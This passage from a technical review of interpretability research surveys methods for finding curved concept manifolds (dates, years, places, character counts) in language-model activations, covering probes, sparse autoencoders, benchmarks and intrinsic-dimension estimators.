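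On the test half, the five rotated time functions had R² values of 0.44, 0.42, 0.39, 0.37 and 0.34, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. Rotation only redistributes predictability among the five, so their average before rotation was also about 0.39. The fitted curve describes where works of a given year lie on average, but about 60% of the variance is unexplained, and individual songs scatter widely around the curve. Modell could still use it to steer the years the model gave.

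The state result has two possible explanations. Llama 2 may represent location on a sheet that bends sharply at state borders, or it may represent location on a smooth sheet and each state along a separate direction. The probe can't distinguish these because the state is a function of the coordinates z, and φ(z) includes everything that is a function of z.

### Fitting a shape chosen in advance

The Manifold Probe infers the shape from the data. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) instead propose shapes for times, dates and places and measure how well the activations fit them.

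Ordinary multidimensional scaling turns a table of distances into a map. The supervised version starts from the distances that the concept values should have if the proposed shape is right. For dates on a circle, a date's label y runs from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. With δ as the difference between two labels, the distance is

d = 2 sin(π × min(δ, 1 − δ)),

the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1. A straight line uses d = δ, a logarithmic line uses the difference between the logarithms of the labels, and a semicircle uses 2 sin(πδ/2). For clusters, d is 0 within a category and 1 between categories.

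The next step is to find a matrix W that projects the activations into three dimensions so that the distances between the projected points match d. In practice, Tiblias and colleagues convert the table of distances into coordinates, then fit a penalised regression from the activations to those coordinates. The method is therefore a linear probe whose targets are points on the proposed shape.

Held-out activations provide the score. The stress S compares their projected distances with the proposed ones:

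S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ².

Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher is better, and a projection that collapsed everything to one point would score 0.

Tiblias and colleagues used prompts that describe three people and ask which one fits a condition. One example gives the day each person took a bus and asks who was first. The eight models were small instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama, the three base models behind them, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. As a control, they shuffled the labels for the three small instruction-tuned models and fitted the same shapes again.

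| What the question concerns | Most common best shape | Models preferring it, of 8 | Best score in each model | Score with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the year | Circle | 7 | 2.1–3.3 | 0.8–1.0 |
| Season | Clusters | 8 | 6.0–8.5 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Duration | Logarithmic line | 8 | 2.7–3.4 | 0.4–0.5 |
| How often something happens | Logarithmic line | 8 | 3.4–3.9 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Year of a historical event | Semicircle | 6 | 1.1–2.6 | 0.5–0.7 |
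| Time of day | Circle | 7 | 1.1–1.5 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Part of the day | Clusters | 8 | 6.2–8.8 | 0.9–1.0 |

The date and season prompts list the same kinds of dates and differ only in the final question. At the end of the prompt, the activations formed a circle when the question was about order and four clusters when it was about seasons, so the shape depends on the task as well as the concept.

The time-of-day results are among the weaker ones. No model scored as high against a circle as the baseline of about 1.66, which comes from assigning the same distance to every pair of times. Tiblias and colleagues found a clear circle at the token that ends the time expression, but no organised shape at the end of the prompt. They also note that the labels for duration and frequency were spaced logarithmically, so the logarithmic lines may come from the dataset.

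Close scores are a more general problem. For dates in Llama 3.1 8B, the circle scored 2.21 and the semicircle 2.04, even though a circle is closed and a semicircle is open. In ordinary cross-validation, the best shape for most tasks was not significantly better than the second, third or fourth. Tiblias and colleagues broke the ties with 500 random resamples of the data. But the resamples all come from the same activations, so drawing more narrows the error bars without adding evidence from new prompts.

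A question about warm and cold months was an extreme case because it has only two answers, and almost any shape fits two clusters. Six of the seven candidate shapes had identical scores. The circle scored 0 only because labels 0 and 1 are the same point on it.

The method also extends to surfaces. For cities around the world, a sphere fitted best in all three models tested. In Llama 3.2 3B, the sphere scored 2.29, compared with 2.07 for a cylinder and 1.93 for a flat map.

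### Contexts that vary with the concept

The spelling of a place name, for example, is not independent of the place's location. Names that begin with "San" are common in California and Texas, so any vector that represents spelling will vary with location. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures this effect by predicting locations from spelling alone and using the result as a baseline for linear probes. For world and US places in Llama 2, spelling accounted for half to two-thirds of the raw R² that Gurnee and Tegmark had published. The probes still recovered 63–77% of what spelling left unexplained, so the activations contain information about location beyond the names. They may not for places in New York City, where spelling reached an R² of 0.33 and the probe reached 0.22 in the 7B model and 0.36 in the 70B model, too close to the baseline to tell apart.

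*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reaches a similar result by a different route. It kept the embeddings of a small model, Pythia-160m, and replaced the weights of all its layers with random numbers, repeating this 100 times. A linear probe on the embeddings alone predicted the coordinates of places with an R² of about 0.45, and a probe on the output of the last random layer reached about 0.38. The probe did better on the trained layers, but much of its score came from the words themselves. A researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have attributed the whole score to the model's layers.

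The Manifold Probe used the US places from the same collection and the smaller of the two Llama 2 models. Part of the shape of the sheet it found may come from the places' names, since spelling correlates with location, but this correlation doesn't invalidate the sheet.

Some concepts are unavoidably dependent because one determines the other. In 23 × 17 = 391, the product of the factors' last digits, 3 × 7 = 21, determines the last digit of the answer. A probe for that digit can therefore succeed by reading this partial product. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, looked for this kind of dependence in three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters doing two-digit addition and multiplication. For each concept, they listed the related concepts in advance, removed those concepts' directions from every activation, and fitted the shape again. They called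 a shape "owned" if the margin by which it fit better than a generic smooth curve grew after the removal, and "inherited" otherwise.

Each of the 1,330 tests covered one concept at one layer of one model, with one way of preprocessing the activations. Of these tests, 19% found an owned shape. The last digit of a product inherited its shape in all 30 of its tests. But the rule is strict, because a shape counts as inherited if removing the related concepts weakens its lead at all. Among the main arithmetic quantities, inherited shapes tracked their concept about as well after the removal as before. The 81% of tests that did not find an owned shape therefore indicate how much the concepts share directions, not how many shapes disappear when the related concepts are removed.

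### Too few examples for the dimension

A Llama 2 activation has 4,096 numbers, and a regression with that many weights can fit 4,096 examples perfectly whatever the targets are. With the 49 weekday prompts from Wurgaft and colleagues, the regression would predict every function of the day perfectly, so the eigenvalue problem could not rank those functions.

Overfitting declines slowly as the number of examples grows beyond the number of dimensions. Half of the songs, films and books gives about 14,750 examples for fitting, or 3.6 per dimension. Without penalties, a regression from these activations onto noise would still explain about 28% of the noise's variance in the fitting data. For the places, with about 8,690 examples, it would explain 47%. The Manifold Probe also searches for the function that fits best, which makes chance fits more likely. Its penalties counteract this, and its test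 scores reveal any overfitting that remains.

Modell says that large models may need tens of thousands of examples and suggests first reducing the dimension of smaller datasets with PCA. But in natural text much of the variation comes from the context, so running PCA before the probe could discard a concept that has a small effect on the activation.

Tiblias and colleagues fitted each projection to at most 500 activations, and activations in Llama 3.2 3B have 3,072 dimensions. With so many more dimensions than data points, the projection could reproduce almost any proposed shape on the data used to fit it. A plot of those points would show a circle even if the labels were arbitrary, so only the scores on held-out data are evidence that the activations have that shape.

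### A projection that can draw the shape itself

Even a good held-out score can be an artifact of the method. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* warns that a positive result from an arbitrarily flexible probe may reflect the probe's power rather than the representation.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) raises a concern about the flexibility of nonlinear probes, but a linear projection can also be too flexible when the concept has few values.

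The usual safeguard is to shuffle the labels. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes the procedure for a linear probe, which is to permute the training labels, refit with the same settings, and evaluate on unshuffled test data. If the score stays high, the probe can fit anything. Tiblias and colleagues use controls of this kind, and most of their shapes pass easily. Passing shows that the activations contain information about the labels, but not that they have the proposed shape.

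A network could have twelve unrelated directions, one for each month, and ignore the day of the month. Its months would have no order and would all be equally far apart. A linear projection could still send the twelve directions to the corners of a regular dodecagon in calendar order. Held-out dates would land on the same corners, because a random split leaves every month in the training data. Compared against a circle, this network would score about 4.5, higher than any of the eight real models. It would also pass the control, because shuffling the labels would ruin the fit.

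A researcher can test whether the months really lie on a flat loop by fitting the projection onto a circle without any dates in March. If they do, the other eleven months determine the projection, and the March activations land between February and April. If the network instead represents each month in an unrelated direction, the other eleven provide no information about where March should go, and its activations land near the centre of the circle.

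Another remedy is to predict the activations from the shape instead of the shape from the activations. Twelve centroids in unrelated directions vary along eleven dimensions, and a circle can account for only two of them, so the circle would fit badly. The second stage of the Manifold Probe predicts in this direction, as does the shape comparison by Kumar and colleagues. Within the subspace where the centroids differ, the comparison models the activations as a shape plus noise. It then ranks the shapes by a Bayesian measure that rewards fit and penalises unused flexibility.

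A ribbon, which Kumar and colleagues define as a helix whose radius changes with the value, ranked first in 1,208 of 1,457 such comparisons. A plain circle ranked first in only four. The ribbon includes the circle and the ordinary helix as special cases, and it ranked first because its extra terms improved the fit by more than the penalty for having them. The ranking covers only the six named shapes and the generic curve, and the true shape may be none of them.

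## Can these manifolds be found without naming the concept first?

The Manifold Probe needs labels, such as a year for every song, and the method of Tiblias and colleagues needs both labels and a proposed shape. Neither can find a manifold for a concept that nobody has labeled. Methods that don't use labels start from activations on ordinary text, and most use a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### Why one curve takes many directions

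An SAE rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(Ex), x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

The matrix E turns the activation into m numbers, and the ReLU function replaces the negative ones with zero. Each number that remains is the strength of one dictionary direction. Training adjusts E and the directions to minimise, over a large body of text,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of nonzero strengths).

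The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the second penalises using many directions at once. The number of directions in use changes in whole steps, so gradient-based training can't minimise it directly, and researchers use a smoother penalty instead. For Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 directions, 16 for every dimension of the activation, on more than a billion tokens.

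The penalty applies to the number of directions active at once, not the size of the dictionary, so adding directions can lower the penalty for representing a loop. Two directions are enough to span the plane of a flat loop, but most points on it would need both. If ten directions are spaced evenly around the loop instead, every point lies within 18° of one of them, and that direction alone reconstructs the point with a squared error of at most 10% of its squared length, and 3% on average. With more directions, the error shrinks and each direction is active on a shorter stretch of the loop.

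Engels and colleagues saw this happen with artificial points on a circle. An SAE with two directions used both for every point, while one with ten spread them around the circle and used only some of them at a time. The placement of the ten directions is arbitrary, since rotating the whole set by a few degrees would work just as well. Two SAEs can therefore have no directions in common and still represent the same circle.

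### Putting the directions back together

To reassemble such a loop, Engels and colleagues clustered dictionary directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Directions on opposite sides of a loop are not similar, but a chain of similar neighbours connects them. For example, if seven weekday directions were evenly spaced around a circle, 51.4° apart, each would have a similarity of 0.62 with its neighbours and −0.90 with the two farthest days.

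For layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they linked each direction to the two most similar ones, deleted links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected piece as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters of between 2 and 1,000 directions. A much lower threshold merges everything into one cluster, and a much higher one leaves every direction on its own. For layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they divided about 25,000 directions into 1,000 clusters with spectral clustering, in which the researcher sets the number of clusters.

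They then ran activations through the SAE again and added up only the directions in one cluster, each scaled by its strength. They left out activations where no direction in the cluster was active. For a good cluster, the resulting points encode one concept, such as the weekday, and little else about the sentence. In an artificial test with two circles in perpendicular planes, the procedure recovered both almost exactly.

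### Testing whether a cluster is one feature

A cluster might also combine two simpler features whose directions happen to be similar. A feature can be split if its parts are independent or are never active together. Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a two-dimensional cloud of points f comes to each.

The separability index is

S(f) = the minimum, over all rotations, of I(a; b).

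a and b are the two coordinates of a rotated point, and I is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero when the coordinates are independent. A low index means that some rotation makes them nearly independent.

The mixture index is

M(f) = the maximum, over v and c, of P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²]).

M is the largest share of the points that fits into one narrow band across the plane. The band's width depends on ε, here 0.1. If two equally common features are never active together, the points lie on two lines, and a band along either line holds at least half of them. For an ideal circle, the fullest band holds about 22%. An irreducible feature, one that can't be split, should have a high S and a low M.

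Engels and colleagues averaged both scores over several pairs of principal components and ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by S × (1 − M). The days of the week came 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th, and the months 28th. The months fell to 105th when the scores were combined another way. The top clusters also included ones for the tokens "such" and "B", which suggest no obvious curve.

Neither index tests whether the points form a loop or follow an order. Seven tight clumps of points scattered at random over the plane could score well on both, because one coordinate could usually be inferred from the other and a narrow band would contain only a few clumps. The scores can shorten the list of candidates, but someone still has to check the plots for a loop or an order.

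Engels and colleagues looked at about 500 of the GPT-2 clusters and about 2,000 from Mistral 7B. The only clear cases were the loops of days and months in both models and the years in GPT-2. They could not tell why they found so few. They may have failed to recognise other features, most features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may have been too weak, or there may be few to find. They also showed that changing an activation within the weekday plane found by this search changes the model's answers.

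The search also found that in Mistral 7B, tokens for "winter" lay between December and January, and tokens for "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday. Averaging activations for a predefined list of month or day names would have missed these tokens.

### What SAEs do to a manifold

The scarcity of clear cases may be due more to SAEs than to language models. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a manifold.

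| | Directions involved | Active at a given point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | As many as the manifold's linear dimension | The same small group everywhere |
| Shattering | Many | One or a few, different on each stretch |
| Dilution | Many | Several, in groups that overlap from one stretch to the next |

Capture would make the search easy, since two directions would contain the whole weekday circle and both would be active for every day. Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture occurs under certain conditions. For a manifold of linear dimension k, the dictionary must include k directions that span its subspace, the reconstruction must be accurate, and no two directions in the dictionary may have a cosine similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more. For a circle, that limit is 1/3. Ten directions spaced evenly around a circle have a similarity of 0.81 with their neighbours, so a dictionary that covers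 the circle this way breaks the condition. The proof also assumes an ideal encoder. It shows that capture is possible, but not whether training produces it.

They tested this on an artificial dataset in which the manifolds were known. They placed 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space and made each activation by adding points from four of them. They then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 directions, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. The SAEs captured the manifolds best when around four directions could be active. Unrelated manifolds shared directions when fewer were allowed, and several redundant directions covered each stretch of a manifold when more were allowed.

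The experiments on Llama 3.1 8B used five kinds of SAE, trained on 500 million tokens at layer 19. They differ mainly in how they limit activations. The standard SAE penalises the sum of activation strengths, TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each token, and BatchTopK keeps a fixed total across a batch of tokens. JumpReLU removes activations below a learned threshold, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 directions, and the main analysis used only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

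The test for capture picks SAE directions one at a time, choosing those that best explain a known manifold, and measures how much of the manifold's variance they reconstruct. If an SAE had captured a circle, the reconstructed variance would level off after two directions. On average over manifolds and SAEs, it levelled off well beyond the manifold's linear dimension. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

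For the year manifold, for example, most of the SAEs had some directions that were active for one year in every ten, depending on the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. Someone who inspected a single last-digit direction would see, say, a detector for years ending in 7 and no sign of a curve.

SAEs still preserve the manifold's geometry. Bhalla and colleagues found that individual directions matched poorly between dictionaries from different SAEs, but the SAEs' responses to points on one manifold matched strongly.

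### Grouping directions by when they are active

Since the directions that share a manifold need not point the same way, Bhalla and colleagues group them by their activity. They record only whether each direction is on (s = 1) or off (s = −1), and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often direction i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly directions i and j are linked when the states of all the others are held fixed, so two directions that co-occur only because each co-occurs with a third get no coupling. Directions with a positive coupling tend to be active together, as under capture, while those with a negative coupling tend to exclude each other, as directions for Tuesday and Friday would on a shattered loop. Both are evidence of a shared manifold, so the method ignores the coupling's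 sign, looks for groups of strongly coupled directions, and keeps those whose variation is mostly low-dimensional.

To compare the Ising couplings with other measures, they used labels to select the three best directions for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature). Both the Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one direction is active given that another is, separated the nine directions cleanly into their three groups. Cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not separate them cleanly. But the test puts cosine similarity at a disadvantage, because with only three directions per manifold there may be no chain of neighbours to connect opposite sides of a loop.

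Once a group of SAE directions was known, projecting the original activations onto the subspace they span gave the best picture of the manifold, more faithful than the one from the SAE's activation strengths.

Without labels, the method recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate groups in a BatchTopK SAE for Llama 3.1 8B. It also found a previously undescribed manifold that tracks how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. But Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping "a workaround, not a solution", because many directions in a diluted dictionary respond to a mixture of things, which makes the couplings less clear.

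### Bilinear autoencoders

The alternative is to train units that can each respond to a whole manifold. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, replace the weighted sums of an SAE with sums of squares:

z = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

The vectors v are perpendicular directions, and the weights λ can be positive or negative. If v₁ and v₂ both have weight 1, z is the squared distance from the origin in their plane, so it is the same at every point of a circular loop centred on the origin in that plane. One unit therefore covers all seven weekdays, whereas an ordinary SAE needs several directions.

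In the same example, z is constant around the loop, so it can't indicate the day, and any other activation at the same distance in the plane gives the same value. The unit identifies only a subspace. To see a shape in it, Dooms and colleagues project activations onto the unit's three main directions and plot them.

The autoencoder also reconstructs a different target, the products of all pairs of numbers in the activation instead of the numbers themselves. An activation of Qwen3.5-0.8B has 1,024 numbers, which give about a million products, but an algebraic shortcut gives the reconstruction error without listing them all. An autoencoder with 8,192 units trains in about 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

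Dooms and colleagues compared units built from a single square, units built from a few squares out of a shared pool, and unrestricted units. Reconstruction improved in that order at every layer they tested. More freedom should reduce the error anyway, so this ordering is weak evidence for curved manifolds. The number of dimensions per unit is more informative. When units could use only a few squares, five dimensions described most of them well, and many needed only one. Unrestricted units spread over most of the available dimensions, so low-dimensional units appeared only when the design restricted how units were built.

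Their results on stability resemble those for SAEs. When autoencoders differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty, their individual units agreed by 15–50%, but the subspace spanned by all the units agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar.

The published examples are suggestive. One unit responds to specific years. Another places uses of the word "drug" among coffee, smoking and alcohol, and a third picks out references to the United States, with small clumps for the separate tokens of "U.S.". Dooms and colleagues chose their main illustrations by hand, and they did not test whether removing a unit changes what the model does, leaving that to later work.

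### Scoring the methods against each other

Appapogu and colleagues built MAxBench to compare ten methods for locating a concept, using six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. Each method yields a region of activation space. The benchmark draws points from that region and moves the model's activation towards each point while the model answers an unrelated request. Another language model then grades whether the concept appears in the answer, whether the text is fluent, and whether it still follows the request. A fourth score measures diversity, so a method that only produces "dog" does badly on animals. The final score is the harmonic mean of the four, from 0 to 2.

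Two of the methods find a single direction. Five find an affine subspace, which is flat but need not pass through the origin. These five are principal component analysis, factor analysis, two kinds of linear probe, and differences between the average activations for each value. The spline of Wurgaft and colleagues is the only method that fits a curved shape. The last two methods, an SAE and the method from *From Directions to Regions* (2026), learn from general text. The latter models activation space as a collection of local regions, each with a centre and a few directions of variation.

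On the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, the five affine methods each averaged between 1.54 and 1.59 across the concepts. The local regions scored 1.40 and the SAE 0.99. Scores for days, the only concept in the main comparison of splines, varied more between models.

| Method | What a person supplies | Gemma-3-27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spline | All seven days, in order | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
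| Spline with some days missing | The other days, in order | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Best affine subspace | Sentences about days | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Best single direction | Sentences with and without days | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.73 |
| Local regions | Examples for choosing a region | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| SAE | Examples for choosing directions | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Prompting, without steering | A request to mention days | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

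The spline was clearly the best method for days on Gemma-3-27B. But on Llama 3.1 8B all five affine methods beat it, and on Qwen-3.5-4B its lead over the best affine method was well within the margin of error. Appapogu and colleagues describe it as the best method overall. On Llama and Qwen, asking the model to mention a day beat every method.

These scores measure how well a method controls the output more than how well it recovers the manifold's shape. A flat subspace that contains the weekday loop also contains the loop's interior, and a method can sample from it successfully without any information about the order of the days. The SAE was also at a disadvantage because its samples were centred on the origin, while the affine methods sampled around the concept's average activation. Appapogu and colleagues found that centring on the average accounts for much of the affine methods' advantage.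 On Gemma-3-1B, sampling in random directions around the average scored 1.39, far above the SAE.

Learning from general text helped with countries, where the local regions of Gemma-3-1B produced 65 instances that were absent from the examples, compared with 36 for the best affine method. For plants and vehicles, the local regions produced fewer new instances than the best affine methods.

### Where a person still comes in

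Even the two methods that learn from general text needed someone to name the concept before MAxBench could score them, because Appapogu and colleagues used examples of each concept to pick the matching SAE directions or local region. In the open-ended searches, someone names the concept at the end, after looking at a plot and recognising, for example, the days of the week. Recognising the concept is easy when each point comes from a token such as "Tuesday", but much harder when the concept is spread over whole phrases.

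The searches all return a subspace and a cloud of points, but no coordinate. A researcher still has to supply its values, decide whether the curve closes, and fit it. The calendar provides the values for the years in GPT-2, but no such list exists for the measurement uncertainty that Bhalla and colleagues found. Until someone defines a scale of uncertainty and labels text with it, nobody can compute centroids along that manifold or check whether its distances mean anything.

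## How many dimensions does the manifold take up, and is it open or closed?

A researcher with a cloud of activations still has to decide how many coordinates it needs and whether a coordinate runs along an open curve or around a loop. Plots can't settle either question, since they show only two or three components. The usual measures of dimension also disagree, even on an artificial loop with a known answer:

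(cos t, sin t, ½ cos 2t, ½ sin 2t), where t runs from 0° to 360°.

One number, t, locates any point on this loop, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. The loop bends through all four directions, so its linear dimension is 4.

### Linear measures

PCA gives each component a variance, written λ. The simplest linear measure of dimension is the number of components needed to reach a share of the total variance that the researcher chooses. The example loop has variances of ½, ½, ⅛ and ⅛, so its measured dimension is two at a threshold of 80%, three at 90% and four at 95%.

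The participation ratio needs no threshold:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the participation ratio as a soft count of the directions in use. If D variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly D. Adding one tiny variance barely changes it, whereas a strict count of nonzero variances would increase by one. For the example loop, the ratio is 1.25² / 0.53, or about 2.9.

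The participation ratio measures how evenly the variance is spread over flat directions, so 2.9 is neither the intrinsic dimension nor the linear dimension. A shapeless four-dimensional cloud with the same variances would have the same ratio. This matters less when the shape is nearly flat. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) compared linear and local measures on small networks that classify text, and the 95% threshold and the participation ratio came closest to the theoretical predictions.

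### Local measures

Local measures of dimension use the fact that a short piece of the example loop is almost straight. Local PCA, for example, runs PCA separately on each point and its neighbours. On a stretch covering one sixth of the loop, a single component explains 96% of the variance, so a 95% threshold gives the correct dimension of 1. On a stretch covering half the loop, a single component explains only 71%, and the same threshold gives 2. Levina and Bickel object to local PCA in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* because the result depends heavily on the choice of regions and thresholds.

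Other local methods use the distances between neighbours. If points lie evenly on a d-dimensional manifold, the number within distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r^d, so doubling r doubles the number of neighbours on a curve and quadruples it on a sheet.

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, turned this into the two-nearest-neighbour estimator. For each point, they divide the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest, which gives a ratio μ of at least 1. If the density is constant out to the second neighbour, then

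P(μ > x) = x^(−d).

On a curve, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points. On a sheet this happens for a quarter of them, and in ten dimensions for about one in a thousand. The density itself drops out of the formula, because packing the points more tightly shrinks both distances by the same factor. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* uses the maximum-likelihood form of the estimate for n points:

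d̂ = n / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μₙ).

Facco and colleagues instead fit a line to −log(1 − F(μ)) plotted against log μ, where F(μ) is the fraction of points whose ratio is at most μ, and take the slope as the dimension. They leave out the 10% of points with the largest ratios because those points can make the slope unstable. This method gave a dimension of 2.01 for 2,500 points on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions.

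Levina and Bickel's estimator uses more neighbours. With Tⱼ as the distance from a point x to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at x is

d̂(x) = (k − 1) / [log(Tₖ/T₁) + log(Tₖ/T₂) + … + log(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁)].

The dimension estimate is averaged over all points and over every k from 10 to 20. Its variance at a single point is about d²/(k − 3), so a larger k makes it steadier. But a larger k also takes in a longer stretch of the manifold, which may be curved.

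| Measure | Result for the example loop |
|---|---|
| Components needed for 90% of the variance | 3 |
| Components needed for 95% of the variance | 4 |
| Participation ratio | 2.9 |
| Local PCA on a sixth of the loop, 95% threshold | 1 |
| Local PCA on half of the loop, 95% threshold | 2 |
| Two nearest neighbours, many random points | About 1 |
| Levina–Bickel, many random points | About 1 |

### A curve that counts characters

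In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a large gap between the two kinds of dimension in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. They studied how it predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. The model receives tokens instead of characters, so it has to compute how many characters have passed since the last line break.

They averaged the activations after layer 2 for every count from 1 to 150. Six principal components accounted for 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. The averages trace a twisting, helix-like curve in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a linear dimension of about 6.

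An ordinary linear probe would not have revealed this. Even though a probe for the character count reached an R² of 0.985 after layer 1, such a fit gives no information about the other directions in which the averages vary.

The curve also has ripples. The averages for neighbouring counts are similar, but as the gap between counts grows, the cosine similarity of their averages becomes negative and then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound "ringing", after the oscillations that follow a sharp peak in a filtered signal.

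One explanation for the ripples is that they are a compromise between capacity and resolution. The model has to distinguish 42 characters from 43, because one character can decide whether the next word fits. If the counts lay along a ray with a spacing of δ, the vector for 150 would be about 150δ long. Transformers also rescale activations before each layer processes them, which removes most of the information in a vector's length. Using 150 perpendicular directions would keep all the counts well apart but take up 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions can keep its vectors about equally long and still separate neighbouring counts.

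For example, 150 values can form a closed loop in six dimensions with coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, cos 3t and sin 3t, all divided by √3. Every vector has length 1, and neighbouring values are 2.2 times as far apart as on a flat circle of radius 1. But cosine similarity no longer falls steadily as values get farther apart along the loop. It drops from 1 to −0.44 for values 74° apart, rises to just above zero at 127°, and falls to −0.33 on the opposite side.

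Gurnee and colleagues support the explanation with two models. In the first, they started with 150 unit vectors around a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, and computed the best approximation in five dimensions, which had ringing. In the second, they simulated 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others, and the points settled into a rippled loop.

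Both models make it plausible that ripples appear whenever many distinguishable values share a few dimensions. However, their evidence that ripples are optimal depends on a pattern of similarities that the researchers chose. Both also use a circle, although a character count has a beginning and an end. Neither reproduces how the real representation becomes coarser at higher counts. The statistics of text are another possible explanation for wave-like components. Attention heads in later layers do use the curve, by comparing it with a similar one for line width.

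The intrinsic dimension of 1 comes from averaging the activations by character count alone, which can't reveal a second coordinate. The individual activations show signs of one. Of three learned dictionary directions that were active at roughly 20 to 45 characters, one responded at every line width, another mostly on wide lines, and the third mostly near the line's end. Line width may therefore shift an activation even when the character count stays the same.

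### Noise, clumps and curvature

Local estimators can measure dimension without using labels that fix the answer in advance, but they need individual activations, which are noisy. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested the two-nearest-neighbour estimator on 500 points from spheres of known dimension, with slight noise in all 32 dimensions of the surrounding space. The estimator gave 18.7 when the true dimension was 1.

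This happens because the noise is large compared with the spacing of the points. On a circle of radius 1, 500 points are about 0.013 apart on average. Noise of 0.05 in each of 32 coordinates moves a point by about 0.28, more than twenty times that spacing. A point's nearest neighbours then depend almost entirely on the noise, which has 32 dimensions.

More data makes this worse, because the neighbours get closer while the noise stays the same. Levina and Bickel found that 100 highly correlated points in five dimensions looked like a line, but 2,000 points filled the space around it. Facco and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller subsets, which increases the distance between neighbours. In their test with 50,000 points on a plane and slight noise in 20 other directions, the estimate stayed near 2 for subsets of around 1,000 points and rose for larger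 ones. A plateau like this indicates the number of directions with substantial variation. With very few points, the estimate falls towards 1, so a low value from a small subset is weak evidence that the manifold has few dimensions.

*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that thinning the data also reduces statistical power. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) keeps all the points and instead compares the distances to farther neighbours, such as the second and fourth. Its estimator, Gride, is more robust to noise and shows how the dimension changes with scale.

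Uneven sampling causes a different error. The estimators assume that density is roughly constant within each neighbourhood. Gupta and colleagues found that weekday activations from web text form seven clumps. In a large sample, the nearest neighbours of a "Tuesday" activation will mostly be other "Tuesday" activations in similar sentences. A local estimator then measures how many ways the context can vary, and the loop connecting the days barely affects the result.

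Curvature affects dimension estimates when the manifold bends a lot over the distance between neighbouring points. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) found that eight estimators were largely unaffected when the curvature of a five-dimensional sphere changed. But increasing a sphere's curvature only shrinks it, so the ratios between distances stay the same. A rippled curve is harder for estimators because stretches that are far apart along the curve can be close in space, so points on one can become neighbours of points on the other.

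Small samples bias the participation ratio downwards. For a sample of P activations, Chun and colleagues' approximation reduces to

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/PR(true)

when the researcher records every number in each activation. From the 49 weekday prompts of Wurgaft and colleagues, a cloud with a true ratio of 50 would score about 25. Chun and colleagues correct the bias by leaving out terms in which the same activation appears twice. They can also remove the effect of noise if the researcher has two noisy measurements of every input.

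### Dimension estimates for whole layers

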